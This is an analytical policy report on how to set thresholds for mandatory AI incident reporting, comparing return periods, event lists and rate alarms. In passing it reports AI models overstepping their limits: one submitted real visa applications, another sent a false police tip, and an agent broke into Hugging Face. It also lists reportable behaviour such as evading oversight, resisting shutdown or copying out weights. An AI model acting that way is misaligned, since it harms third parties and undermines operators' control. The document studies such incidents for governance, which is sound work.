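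Legislators can also explain a return period to the public. Few people have an informed view on whether the threshold should be 300 million or 600 million dollars, but most can understand "about once in ten years". Legislators would still need a reason to prefer ten years to twenty, and I doubt that "once in ten years" is any less arbitrary than a threshold of 50 people.

### Return periods in French and Australian law

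France has for years used a return period to define a catastrophe. Its insurance code provides compensation for "natural catastrophes", which legislators in 1982 defined by their effects because they could not list every kind. Under a 2014 government circular on floods, heavy rain or a river's flow qualifies if its return period is at least ten years.

Maimone (2024), in *L’impossible clarification de la définition de la catastrophe naturelle*, read the decrees issued under this test and found that ministers often ignored it. They recognized one storm as a natural disaster because of its combined rainfall and lightning, and some floods because of the debris they carried or how wet the soil already was. In November 2023, they recognized a flood in the commune of Leulinghem, noting only that they had requested further expert analysis. Maimone suspects that political pressure explains this decision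 and that publicity helps a town's case.

The same scheme uses fixed numbers for other disasters. An earthquake must exceed magnitude 5 and reach intensity VI, and a cyclone's winds must average at least 145 km/h over ten minutes or gust to 215 km/h. Maimone found that ministers applied these tests consistently. This is the closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of threshold, and the fixed numbers were applied more consistently. But it is weak evidence against return periods themselves, because the circular also let ministers recognize "extraordinary" rainfall that did not meet the ten-year test. A reporting rule could leave out such an exception.

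A more basic difference between French floods and AI incidents is that AI has no equivalent of a rain or river gauge. These gauges take readings whether or not anyone is harmed, so hydrologists have long records of ordinary days. Under the 1982 law, ministers must judge how abnormal the natural event was, not how much damage it did, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Without gauges, anyone setting an AI threshold would have to calculate return periods from the harm itself, which leaves far fewer observations.

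Australia used a longer return period for drought aid. Between 1997 and 2012, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture, a drought counted as an "exceptional circumstance" only if it was significant and of a kind that occurred no more than once every 20 to 25 years. It also had to cause a rare and severe fall in farm income lasting more than 12 months. The rationale, according to the Productivity Commission's *drought support* inquiry, was that even the most prudent farmer cannot manage some events alone. An AI rule could also combine an event's rarity with its effect.

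The *Drought plan review report* describes these arrangements as inequitable, with eligibility depending on administrative "lines on maps". An AI rule would draw its lines around developers or countries instead of farming districts, but companies just inside them would make similar complaints. The government also commissioned the Bureau of Meteorology and CSIRO's *Drought*, which assesses the 20-to-25-year standard under a changing climate.

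### Insurance capital and catastrophe bonds

Insurance regulators use return periods to set how much capital an insurer must hold. Under Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' finances, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of absorbing its losses over the next year. The remaining 0.5% is the chance of losses too large for that capital to absorb, which would occur once in 200 years on average, so the rule is called the "1-in-200-year standard".

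If insurers covered AI losses on a large scale, they would need to estimate the 1-in-200-year AI loss, and a reporting regulator could use the same data and models. The regulator would still need to calculate its own figure, because Solvency II concerns everything one insurer could lose in a year, including on its investments, while a reporting threshold concerns the harm from one incident across a whole population. For example, an insurer with few AI customers could have a small 1-in-200-year AI loss while the industry faced a very large one.

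People trying to build an AI insurance market doubt that past losses can support estimates of return periods. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is changing too fast for models based on loss history to keep up, and propose using tests of a system's performance instead. They also want a shared incident database and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. They follow insurers in defining "catastrophic risk" loosely, as losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and attach no return period to it. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds that there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate how likely extreme losses are to occur together, and recommends borrowing from cloud outages and software supply-chain failures.

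Catastrophe bonds are another way to cover extreme losses. Investors put money into a fund and receive high interest, but they lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. For natural disasters, the pricing can use the same statistics as the invented loss record. *Extremal Analysis of Flooding Risk and Management* (2021), for example, uses a rate of large losses and a generalized Pareto distribution to help price a flood bond.

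AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes similar bonds for AI developers. It considers three triggers for a payout:

- Court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow fast payment. The difficulty is choosing events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Insurers call this a parametric trigger.
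- Total AI losses across the industry could pass a set amount. This avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

None of these is a return-period threshold. Rarity affects only how much investors are paid. The commentary assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of the fund each year and would want a premium of four to six times that on top, for a total of 10% to 14% of the fund a year. At those rates, five developers each paying about 10 million dollars a year could support a fund of 350 to 500 million dollars. If every payout emptied the fund, an average loss of 2% a year would mean one payout every 50 years on average. The 2% is a guess, and the commentary calls the true probability "highly uncertain".

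The market price of a bond could only partly improve the estimate, because it reflects both the expected loss and the premium investors want on top of it. Suppose a bond pays 12%. If investors want a premium of five times the expected loss, the expected loss is 2%, or one complete payout in 50 years. If they want a premium of twice the expected loss, it is 4%, or one in 25 years. The commentary gives a historical range of about two to five for this multiple, so the same price is consistent with either return period. Trout and colleagues add that investors would know much less than developers about the risk, and that someone would still have to assess it before issuing a bond.

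Ordinary insurance may not supply the missing evidence either. The failure of a widely used AI model could cause losses for many insurers at once, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such a failure as outside conventional private insurance. If insurers do not cover these failures, their claims records will not show how often they happen.

Other work applies parts of the method to AI for different purposes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses peaks over threshold to estimate rare losses while training AI agents. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) calculates return levels for the running time of machine-learning systems, and measures the return period in queries instead of years. A reporting rule could also count queries if usage were growing quickly. *An Artificial Intelligence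 Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates losses from assumed minimum, likely and maximum values. Its example keeps only the values between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which discards the extreme losses that a return-period threshold depends on.

### Perrier's tipping points

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect Pareto tails from AI. If the argument worked, it would support fitting this kind of curve even with few incidents on record. The paper contains no data, and its main derivation has an error, though part of the argument still holds.

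Perrier imagines a quantity α that varies at random, such as the computing power given to a system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value, α_c, the system is safe and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a dangerous state and the loss can be very large. The central claim is that, for large y,

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of a huge loss is essentially the same as limiting the chance of crossing α_c.

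The two sides of this equation cannot stay equal. As y grows, the chance of a loss above y falls towards zero, because every loss is finite. But if the offset shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing α_c at all, which Perrier assumes is positive.

The paper combines two incompatible cases. In one, the loss is largest just above the critical value α_c and shrinks as α rises further, so very large losses occur only when α lands in a thin strip just above α_c. Suppose α is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of length 1, the top 0.1 of the interval is above α_c, and the loss there is 1/(α − α_c). The chance of crossing α_c is 10%. For the loss to exceed 1,000, α must be less than 0.001 above α_c, which has a probability of 0.1%. Perrier's equation instead uses the probability that α lands beyond that strip, which is 9.9%.

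This case does produce a Pareto tail. In the example, a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, so ξ is 1. More generally, suppose the system's state grows like (α − α_c)^(−m) near the critical value and the loss is the state raised to the power p. If α has a positive probability density just above α_c, then ξ = mp. Perrier equates ξ with 1/(mp), the reciprocal of this value.

The other case is Perrier's worked example, a "fold" described by the function x³ − αx. Here the state grows like the square root of α − α_c, so a larger loss requires a larger offset past the critical value, and η(y) grows with y instead of shrinking. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to α − α_c, so its tail has the same shape as the tail of α and is Pareto only if the tail of α is. The loss also has an upper limit if α has one.

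The fold also lacks the jump that the argument depends on. Below the fold's critical value, the function has no stable state, safe or unsafe. Just above that value, the stable state starts near zero and grows continuously.

In both cases, Pr(Y > y) ≤ Pr(α ≥ α_c) for any positive y. A large loss cannot happen without a crossing, so making crossings rarer lowers the upper bound on the chance of every large loss. This bound may be far too high, as in the example, where it is 10% and the true chance is 0.1%. The corrected first case also shows that a tipping point can produce a Pareto tail, but not that AI systems have such tipping points. Perrier does not specify what α would be in practice. If researchers identified it, a regulator would have good reason to require a report whenever a system crossed α_c, whether or not any harm followed.

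### What the method assumes

A return-period threshold for AI incidents would rest on six assumptions:

1. Severity has a numerical scale. Deaths and dollars do, but a breach of fundamental rights, which counts as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, has no obvious one.
2. The record includes every event above u. If the regulator in the invented example missed half the incidents, regardless of their size, λ would be 3 instead of 6. With ξ at 0.8, the calculated ten-year level would fall from 646 million to 365 million dollars.
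3. Events are independent. The standard model, which *Impact of Global Warming on Extreme Rainfall in Taiwan* (2025) sets out, treats the size of each excess as unrelated to the other excesses and to when they occur. One faulty AI model could cause losses at many companies at once. *evgam* (2020), a statistical software package, can adjust for clusters by multiplying λ by a number between 0 and 1.
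4. The tail is regular, and u is high enough for the generalized Pareto distribution to fit. The largest losses must also follow the same pattern as the smaller ones. A record made up of software outages would give little information about a pandemic that someone started with AI help.
5. The rate is constant, so that λ stays the same from year to year even if people use AI much more.
6. The severity distribution is constant, so that σ and ξ stay the same as AI systems become more capable. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

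## Reporting certain kinds of event whatever the harm

An event-type trigger requires none of those six assumptions, because it doesn't depend on the size or rarity of the harm. Public health, aviation and nuclear power already have such rules. There are several proposals for AI, including a bill in Congress, but so far very little law.

### Smallpox and engine debris

Countries report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. Annex 2 requires a government to notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. The same duty covers SARS and new kinds of influenza that spread among people (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). It applies however few people are ill, and whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

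Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since the 1970s. A single case now would mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or someone had released it, and it might already be spreading. If governments waited for 50 deaths, they would miss the weeks when it was easiest to contain.

The annex also covers outbreaks that are not on its short list. Officials consider whether the outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could cross borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. They must notify the WHO if at least two of these are true.

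American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, even if nobody is hurt. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives three examples: a fire in flight, a crew member too ill to work, and an engine failure that throws debris anywhere except out of the exhaust. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even in a small spill.

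Nuclear plants report failures that are even further from causing harm. In 2024 a company in Connecticut notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment structure had been out of service for eight hours. That structure matters only if the reactor core melts down, and there was no sign of a meltdown.

In all these cases, the operator can see for itself whether the event happened. A pilot, for example, knows whether there was a fire and does not have to estimate how many people it might have killed.

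### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

Gomez and colleagues have designed a similar test for AI. It decides whether an incident needs an international response, so a national regulator would have to adapt it. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order:

1. **Causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor records a level of confidence and discards incidents that AI did not help to cause.
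2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it involved a military system? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did model weights leave the developer's hands without permission? Did the developer lose control of the model? Any of these means immediate escalation, even if no harm has followed.
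4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. **Harm.** Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

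Severe harm that crosses borders leads to escalation. A near miss leads only to an "alert", in which countries share information or offer help. Incidents that meet none of these tests are discarded.

Rarity is not a criterion. Gomez and colleagues considered whether an incident's novelty should count but decided that novelty alone was not enough. They also left out the intentions of whoever was responsible, which an assessor can rarely establish in the first hours.

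Because the criteria test for causation first, an incident in which AI's role is still unproven may never reach the immediate triggers in the third step. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged ricin plot in India partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A government that finds smallpox reports it before tracing the source. A rule for AI could likewise require a report as soon as AI's role is suspected, as the EU's Article 73 does after a death.

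### Why developers see the event but not the damage

Gomez and colleagues justify reporting before harm when three conditions hold together:

- There is little time to act.
- Without action, severe and irreversible harm is likely.
- No single party can see both the event that creates the risk and the harm that results.

Suppose a developer's logs show that a user obtained useful instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen and then stopped using the account. The developer cannot tell whether the user gave up, failed or succeeded. If patients arrive at a hospital four months later, their doctors will not know about the conversation and will have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. If the law requires the developer to report only after 50 casualties, the developer will have no way to count them and so will not know when it must report.

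Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They argue that reports should be mandatory because developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller case from 2026 that shows the same division. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic could find out what its model had sent, but only the department could confirm that nobody had processed the applications.

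Developers also miss events involving their own models. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. If the reporting deadline starts at discovery, as it does in California, requiring reports of certain types of event gives a developer no reason to look harder for them.

The three conditions fit some of the immediate triggers better than others. Theft of model weights and help with weapons satisfy the third condition well, because the harm would happen far from the developer. The third condition fits less well if an agent escapes its controls but stays inside the developer's own network, because the developer may then see both the event and all the damage.

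The second condition may be too strict for a report. Suppose a report costs $100,000 in staff time, the disaster it warns of would cost $1 billion, and a warning would prevent a tenth of the loss. With these invented numbers, the report is worth making if the event leads to disaster more than once in 1,000 times (0.001 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $100,000), a probability well below "likely". A high probability is easier to defend as a condition for an international response, which costs far more than a report.

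### Letting safety claims define the list

Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. The case is a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security, based on specific claims that are each supported by evidence such as test results. Developers would report any event that weakens one of these claims, rather than events on a fixed list.

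For example, a developer might claim that its system cannot help someone without cybersecurity training to intercept and alter communications within critical infrastructure. If it then discovers that the system is coaching an untrained attacker to do this at an electricity substation, the claim is false, and the developer must tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency would coordinate any emergency response, and could later investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

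Ortega prefers this approach to the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. A developer's night staff may not know enough about water treatment to judge what harm an attack on a plant could plausibly cause. If the company has already written down what its system should be unable to do, much of the judgment has been made before the emergency.

Ortega acknowledges that a developer could exploit the rule by making fewer claims, since it would then have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk".

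The broader a claim is, the harder it is to decide what weakens it. In terms of probability, an event E weakens a claim C if P(C | E) is less than P(C), meaning that the claim is less likely to be true given the event. Read literally, that would include an event that lowered confidence from 99% to 98.99%, so a workable rule would need a minimum drop. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to later research. His proposal covers only systems that the public can already use, although he notes that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use.

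### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that puts a list of this kind into legal language. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would first decide which models and developers the law covers. Those developers would then have to report:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access
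- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy out its own weights
- capabilities that could substantially help cyberattacks on important systems
- evidence that a model, without prompting, can substantially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious security implications
- capabilities that could help people to build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise build.

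Three of the five categories concern what a model can do, so a developer might have to file a report because of a test result, before the model had done anything outside the laboratory. That is earlier than in smallpox reporting, which requires a patient.

A further clause requires developers to report near misses, in which one of these events was "reasonably likely to occur", would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's incompetence. The AI Incident Database defines near harm similarly.

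The developer must report an event within 7 days of when it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. Commerce must require faster reports of any imminent or continuing danger, and must tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving such a report. Penalties are up to 2 million dollars per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

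In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments also could not use its contents to regulate or punish that developer, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The developer would still be liable for anything proved from other sources. These limits address the conflict between learning and accountability, since, as Hoefer notes, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as a regulator.

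LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. By late August it had two Democratic cosponsors and no recorded votes, according to PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Hoefer reports that three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance in October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing both. An older voluntary agreement, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying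 capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found few details of how companies use it.

| Rule | Example of an event that needs no harm | First report due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Annex 2 | One case of smallpox | 24 hours after assessment | In force |
| US aviation rules | Fire in flight | Immediately | In force |
| Ortega's proposal | A model does what its safety case ruled out | 24 hours | Research proposal |
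| AI Incident Reporting Act | A model tries to evade oversight | 7 days | Bill |

### Too many reports?

The bill's first category has no minimum level of seriousness. A coding agent that tries a blocked command a second time could be attempting to "circumvent safeguards". If agents ran 10 million sessions a day and one in a million contained such an attempt, about 3,650 events a year would be reportable. Near misses could add many more. The penalties would encourage cautious lawyers to report everything.

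Experience in aviation suggests that a reporting system can handle numbers like these. NASA's voluntary scheme has averaged roughly 40,000 reports a year since 1975. People also don't necessarily stop filing reports when there are many to file. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's systems.

These figures measure volume and coverage, not the effort of preparing each report, and an AI report may take much longer to prepare than a short report about a bird. The October guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause, which could take engineers weeks. The sensible remedy is to separate urgent reports from routine ones. Stolen weights could require a call within a day, while minor attempts to get round safeguards could go into a monthly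 table of counts. The bill directs Commerce to minimize "undue reporting burden", which might leave room for this, but it sets the same 7-day limit for every category.

### New failures and vague terms

A list of reportable events can also miss events its drafters did not imagine, or exclude events it should cover. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

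The AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exclusion. It leaves out behaviour only if the developer saw it solely because a test was designed to produce it, the model is not in general use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in general use. The bill also lets Commerce add new kinds of event by regulation. That is slower than the WHO's second route, under which officials can apply four general questions to an unfamiliar disease on the day they find it. An AI law could similarly pair its list with a short general test, but this would bring back some of the vagueness that a list is supposed to remove.

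"Loss of control" is still a vague term, since it could describe an agent that edits a file outside its assigned folder or one that its developer cannot shut down. The October guidance is more precise because it refers to controls that the operator actually put in place, and it excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident under this definition, but someone still has to decide which actions are "significant". The bill instead names particular behaviours, but "attempting to" deceive or evade requires a developer to infer what a model was trying to do. Two engineers reading the same log could disagree about that more easily than about whether a fire broke out in flight.

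Despite these difficulties, a rule that requires reports of certain kinds of event can produce reports when a harm threshold would produce none. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In September 2026, CNA found no general US duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour before it causes concrete harm, although California's clause on deceptive models covers one kind of dangerous behaviour.

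### The probability behind a list

Drafters of a list still have to judge probabilities, but they do so in advance. Smallpox is on the WHO's list because its normal frequency is zero and because doctors know from long experience how it spreads and how often it kills. Aviation regulators have investigated enough engine failures to know which ones tend to come before crashes. Drafters of AI lists have no comparable record of how often stolen model weights or an escaped agent leads to a disaster.

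A return period depends on how many disasters happen each year, while a list of reportable events depends on an estimate of the chance that a given event will lead to a disaster. Multiplying that chance by the number of such events each year gives the yearly rate of disasters from that cause. If thieves stole model weights 20 times a year and 1% of thefts led to a disaster, there would be 0.2 such disasters a year, or one every five years.

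Both the 20 and the 1% could change after a legislature had voted. Stealing the weights of a model that can barely write working code is much less dangerous than stealing those of a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, yet the same words in a statute would cover both. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could respond by changing which models the law covers or by adding kinds of event, but the bill gives it no express power to remove a kind of event that turns out to be harmless.

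## Alarms on abnormal rates

Lists of reportable events can go out of date as risks change. A rate alarm instead requires a report when a harm becomes more frequent or more severe than usual.

Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not "serious" on their own. Manufacturers must state in advance the frequency they expect, the period over which they will count incidents, and the statistical method they will use. A medical device can be software, so the rule may already cover some medical AI. But as of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no framework written for AI that used the same principle.

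### Harms with no start date

Rate alarms are most clearly justified for what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions". These are continuing harms that are small in each case, affect many people, and have no start or end date. They are not hazards, because the harm is already happening. Examples are psychological harm from talking to chatbots, gradual manipulation, and a slow decline in the reliability of public information.

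According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues cite a different OpenAI figure, published in October 2025: about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Neither figure counts people whom a chatbot has harmed. Many of these users would have been unwell anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. A sharp rise in either figure just after the release of a new model would be better evidence of harm than the level itself.

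Thresholds designed for single events work badly for such harms. When Gomez and colleagues applied their eight escalation criteria to psychological harm from chatbots, no single category of harm reached level 4 ("severe"), but the criterion for cross-border harm was always met because the users live all over the world. A regulator could escalate the matter every day or never, and neither would be useful.

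Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose bringing this approach to AI in three steps:

1. **Agree on categories of harm.** OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness. Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential", and found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. The two categories overlap but are not the same, so nobody can compare the figures or add them together.
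2. **Measure continuously.** So far, developers have published one-off studies instead of regular figures.
3. **Set tolerances.** A report would be due after a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or the crossing of a fixed limit for a particular harm.

### A control chart with numbers

A control chart is the standard way to detect a spike. It plots each month's count against a fixed line and triggers an alarm when the count reaches the line. To decide where to put the line, a statistician calculates how often chance alone would produce a count that high.

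Suppose a regulator receives an average of 4 reports a month of some harm. If the events are independent and the average rate is constant, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k reports is e^(−4) × 4^k / k!. The chance of 10 or more reports in a month is then 0.81%, so an alarm set at 10 reports a month would sound falsely about once every ten years.

If the true rate doubles to 8 reports a month, the chance of 10 or more in a given month rises to about 28%. The alarm would then take about three and a half months on average (1/0.28) to sound. A lower threshold would sound the alarm sooner but produce more false alarms.

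| Alarm level (reports in a month) | False alarms if the rate stays at 4 | Average delay if the rate rises to 6 | Average delay if the rate rises to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | once in 4 years | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 | once in 10 years | 12 months | 3.5 months |
| 11 | once in 29 years | 23 months | 5.4 months |
| 12 | once in 91 years | 50 months | 8.9 months |

An alarm level is therefore a return-period threshold, applied to the number of reports instead of the size of one event. At the usual rate, a month with 10 or more reports has a return period of about ten years. A legislature that wanted a false alarm only about once in 30 years would set the alarm at 11 reports.

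A threshold on counts needs a much shorter record than a threshold on severity. Two years of reports at 4 a month would give the regulator about 96 events from which to estimate the usual rate, but a loss expected once in ten years would probably not have happened in that time. The estimate would still be rough, because two years of data could easily average 4 a month when the true rate was 4.8. False alarms would then come about every three years instead of every ten.

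The Poisson assumption is a bigger problem, because AI incidents tend to cluster. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean for incidents involving driverless cars and deepfakes. Part of that came from growth over the years, but even after adjustments for growth and media attention, the deepfake counts varied 1.85 times as much as a Poisson model allows. If the variance were twice the mean in the invented example, an alarm set at 10 could sound falsely about every 22 months. The regulator would have to raise the threshold to 14 to keep false alarms at least ten years apart on average.

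A control chart considers each month alone, so it is slow to catch a small but lasting rise. A cumulative-sum chart carries the excess forward from month to month. Here, for example, it could keep a running total, S, that grows when there are more than 5 reports and shrinks when there are fewer, but never goes below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + reports this month − 5)

Monthly counts of 6, 7, 6 and 8 would take S from zero to 1, 3, 4 and 7. An alarm set at 7 would go off in the fourth month, although no month reached 10 reports. With Poisson counts, this chart would give a false alarm about once in nine years, nearly as rarely as the first chart, but it would detect a rise from 4 to 6 reports a month in about 7 months instead of 12.

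### Six phases of incident emergence

Abraham and colleagues describe six phases to help a regulator decide what to do about a change, which neither chart does. They adapted the phases from the way health agencies managed COVID-19 with incomplete case counts.

| Phase | Pattern of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | None on record, possibly because nobody noticed them |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
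| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Growing faster than use, with no effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Stable at a persistently high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing, but less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent and mild, because controls work |

A type of incident can also move backwards, for example from "endemic, mitigated" to "endemic, unmitigated" if a safeguard stops working. Each phase would call for a different response, from monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting. A regulator could therefore use a change of phase as a reporting threshold and impose stricter duties for any harm that has entered rapid expansion.

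Abraham and colleagues tried to assign the phases automatically, using the level and recent trend of incidents in the AI Incident Database. They concluded that a panel of experts should make the final decision. For driverless cars, the automatic phases matched those from official collision records only slightly more often than expected by chance. A statistical model also lacks information that experts have, such as where a company has started a new service and whether anyone can stop the harm.

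They also worry about the influence of careless declarations. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale and called the blog post a study.

The case for a panel is plausible but largely untested. Abraham and colleagues did the expert reading for driverless cars themselves, so they did not show that two independent panels would choose the same phase.

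### The deepfake study

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. The monthly count stayed near zero until the end of 2022, then surged in 2023.

Such a surge could reflect more harm, more use or more attention. To separate these, they built a model that predicted each month's count from Google searches for "deepfake", a curve for growth over time, and the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, which was a rough substitute for use. They also raised the counts for the latest four months to allow for late reports. They measured risk as the gap between the actual count and the prediction.

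An algorithm then searched for dates when the average of this measure shifted, and found a step up in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw counts. The measure stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. There were 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before the step and 6.5 after it. The researchers labelled the first 60 months "dormant" and the last 43 "endemic".

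They set the outbreak threshold at 2 standard deviations, with a second test for rapid growth. By their count, no month qualified as an outbreak, so an alarm set at that threshold would never have gone off, even though the number of incidents per month had risen more than twentyfold.

Several details weaken this result:

- The algorithm gave every month in a stretch the same phase, based on the average for the whole stretch. The paper describes 0.43 as the highest monthly value after the step, but this is the average. When the researchers divided the series more finely, 25 of the 43 months averaged 0.69, so some single months must have been well above 0.43. The averages cannot show whether any of them passed 2.
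- The date of the step depends on the settings. In the finer division, the measure does not move clearly above its long-run mean until January 2023, when the raw counts also rose.
- The prediction already included accelerating growth over time. An increase that followed this curve would not appear as excess risk, which may be one reason why no outbreak appeared.
- Every incident counts equally, whether it is a demonstration video or a fraud worth millions of dollars.

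The phase label also depended on human judgment. The six-phase rules classified the last 43 months as "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because they had no evidence that any outside intervention had lastingly reduced the risk. They found a large drop after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but they compared only the three months before the change with the three months after. At 0.3 incidents a month, those six months would contain about two incidents, which is too few to attribute the drop to the policy change.

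An alarm for spikes can still miss a lasting shift. In the earlier example of a simple control chart, the alarm at 10 soon sounds after the rate doubles from 4 to 8 a month. But if the regulator recalculates the baseline every year, 8 becomes the usual rate, and a ten-year false-alarm standard raises the threshold to 16. The alarm is then silent even though the harm is twice as common as before. A regulator can avoid this by keeping the original baseline or adding a fixed ceiling.

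Mengesha and colleagues compare total harm and total use between two periods, such as 2024 and 2025, and classify the harm as escalating, mitigating, concentrating or receding. Their method can detect a lasting shift but has the opposite weakness of missing a spike that rises and falls within one period, so a regulator would want both kinds of test.

### Finding affected groups in individual reports

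An overall rate can also stay normal while one group suffers much more than others, and a single report cannot reveal this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that some individual experiences make sense only when someone analyses the reports together. It finds that many reporting systems lack this analysis and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

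*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for abnormal rates that can be run as reports arrive. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If young men are 10% of users but 25% of those reporting harm, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The test flags a group once there is strong evidence that this factor exceeds a chosen value, β.

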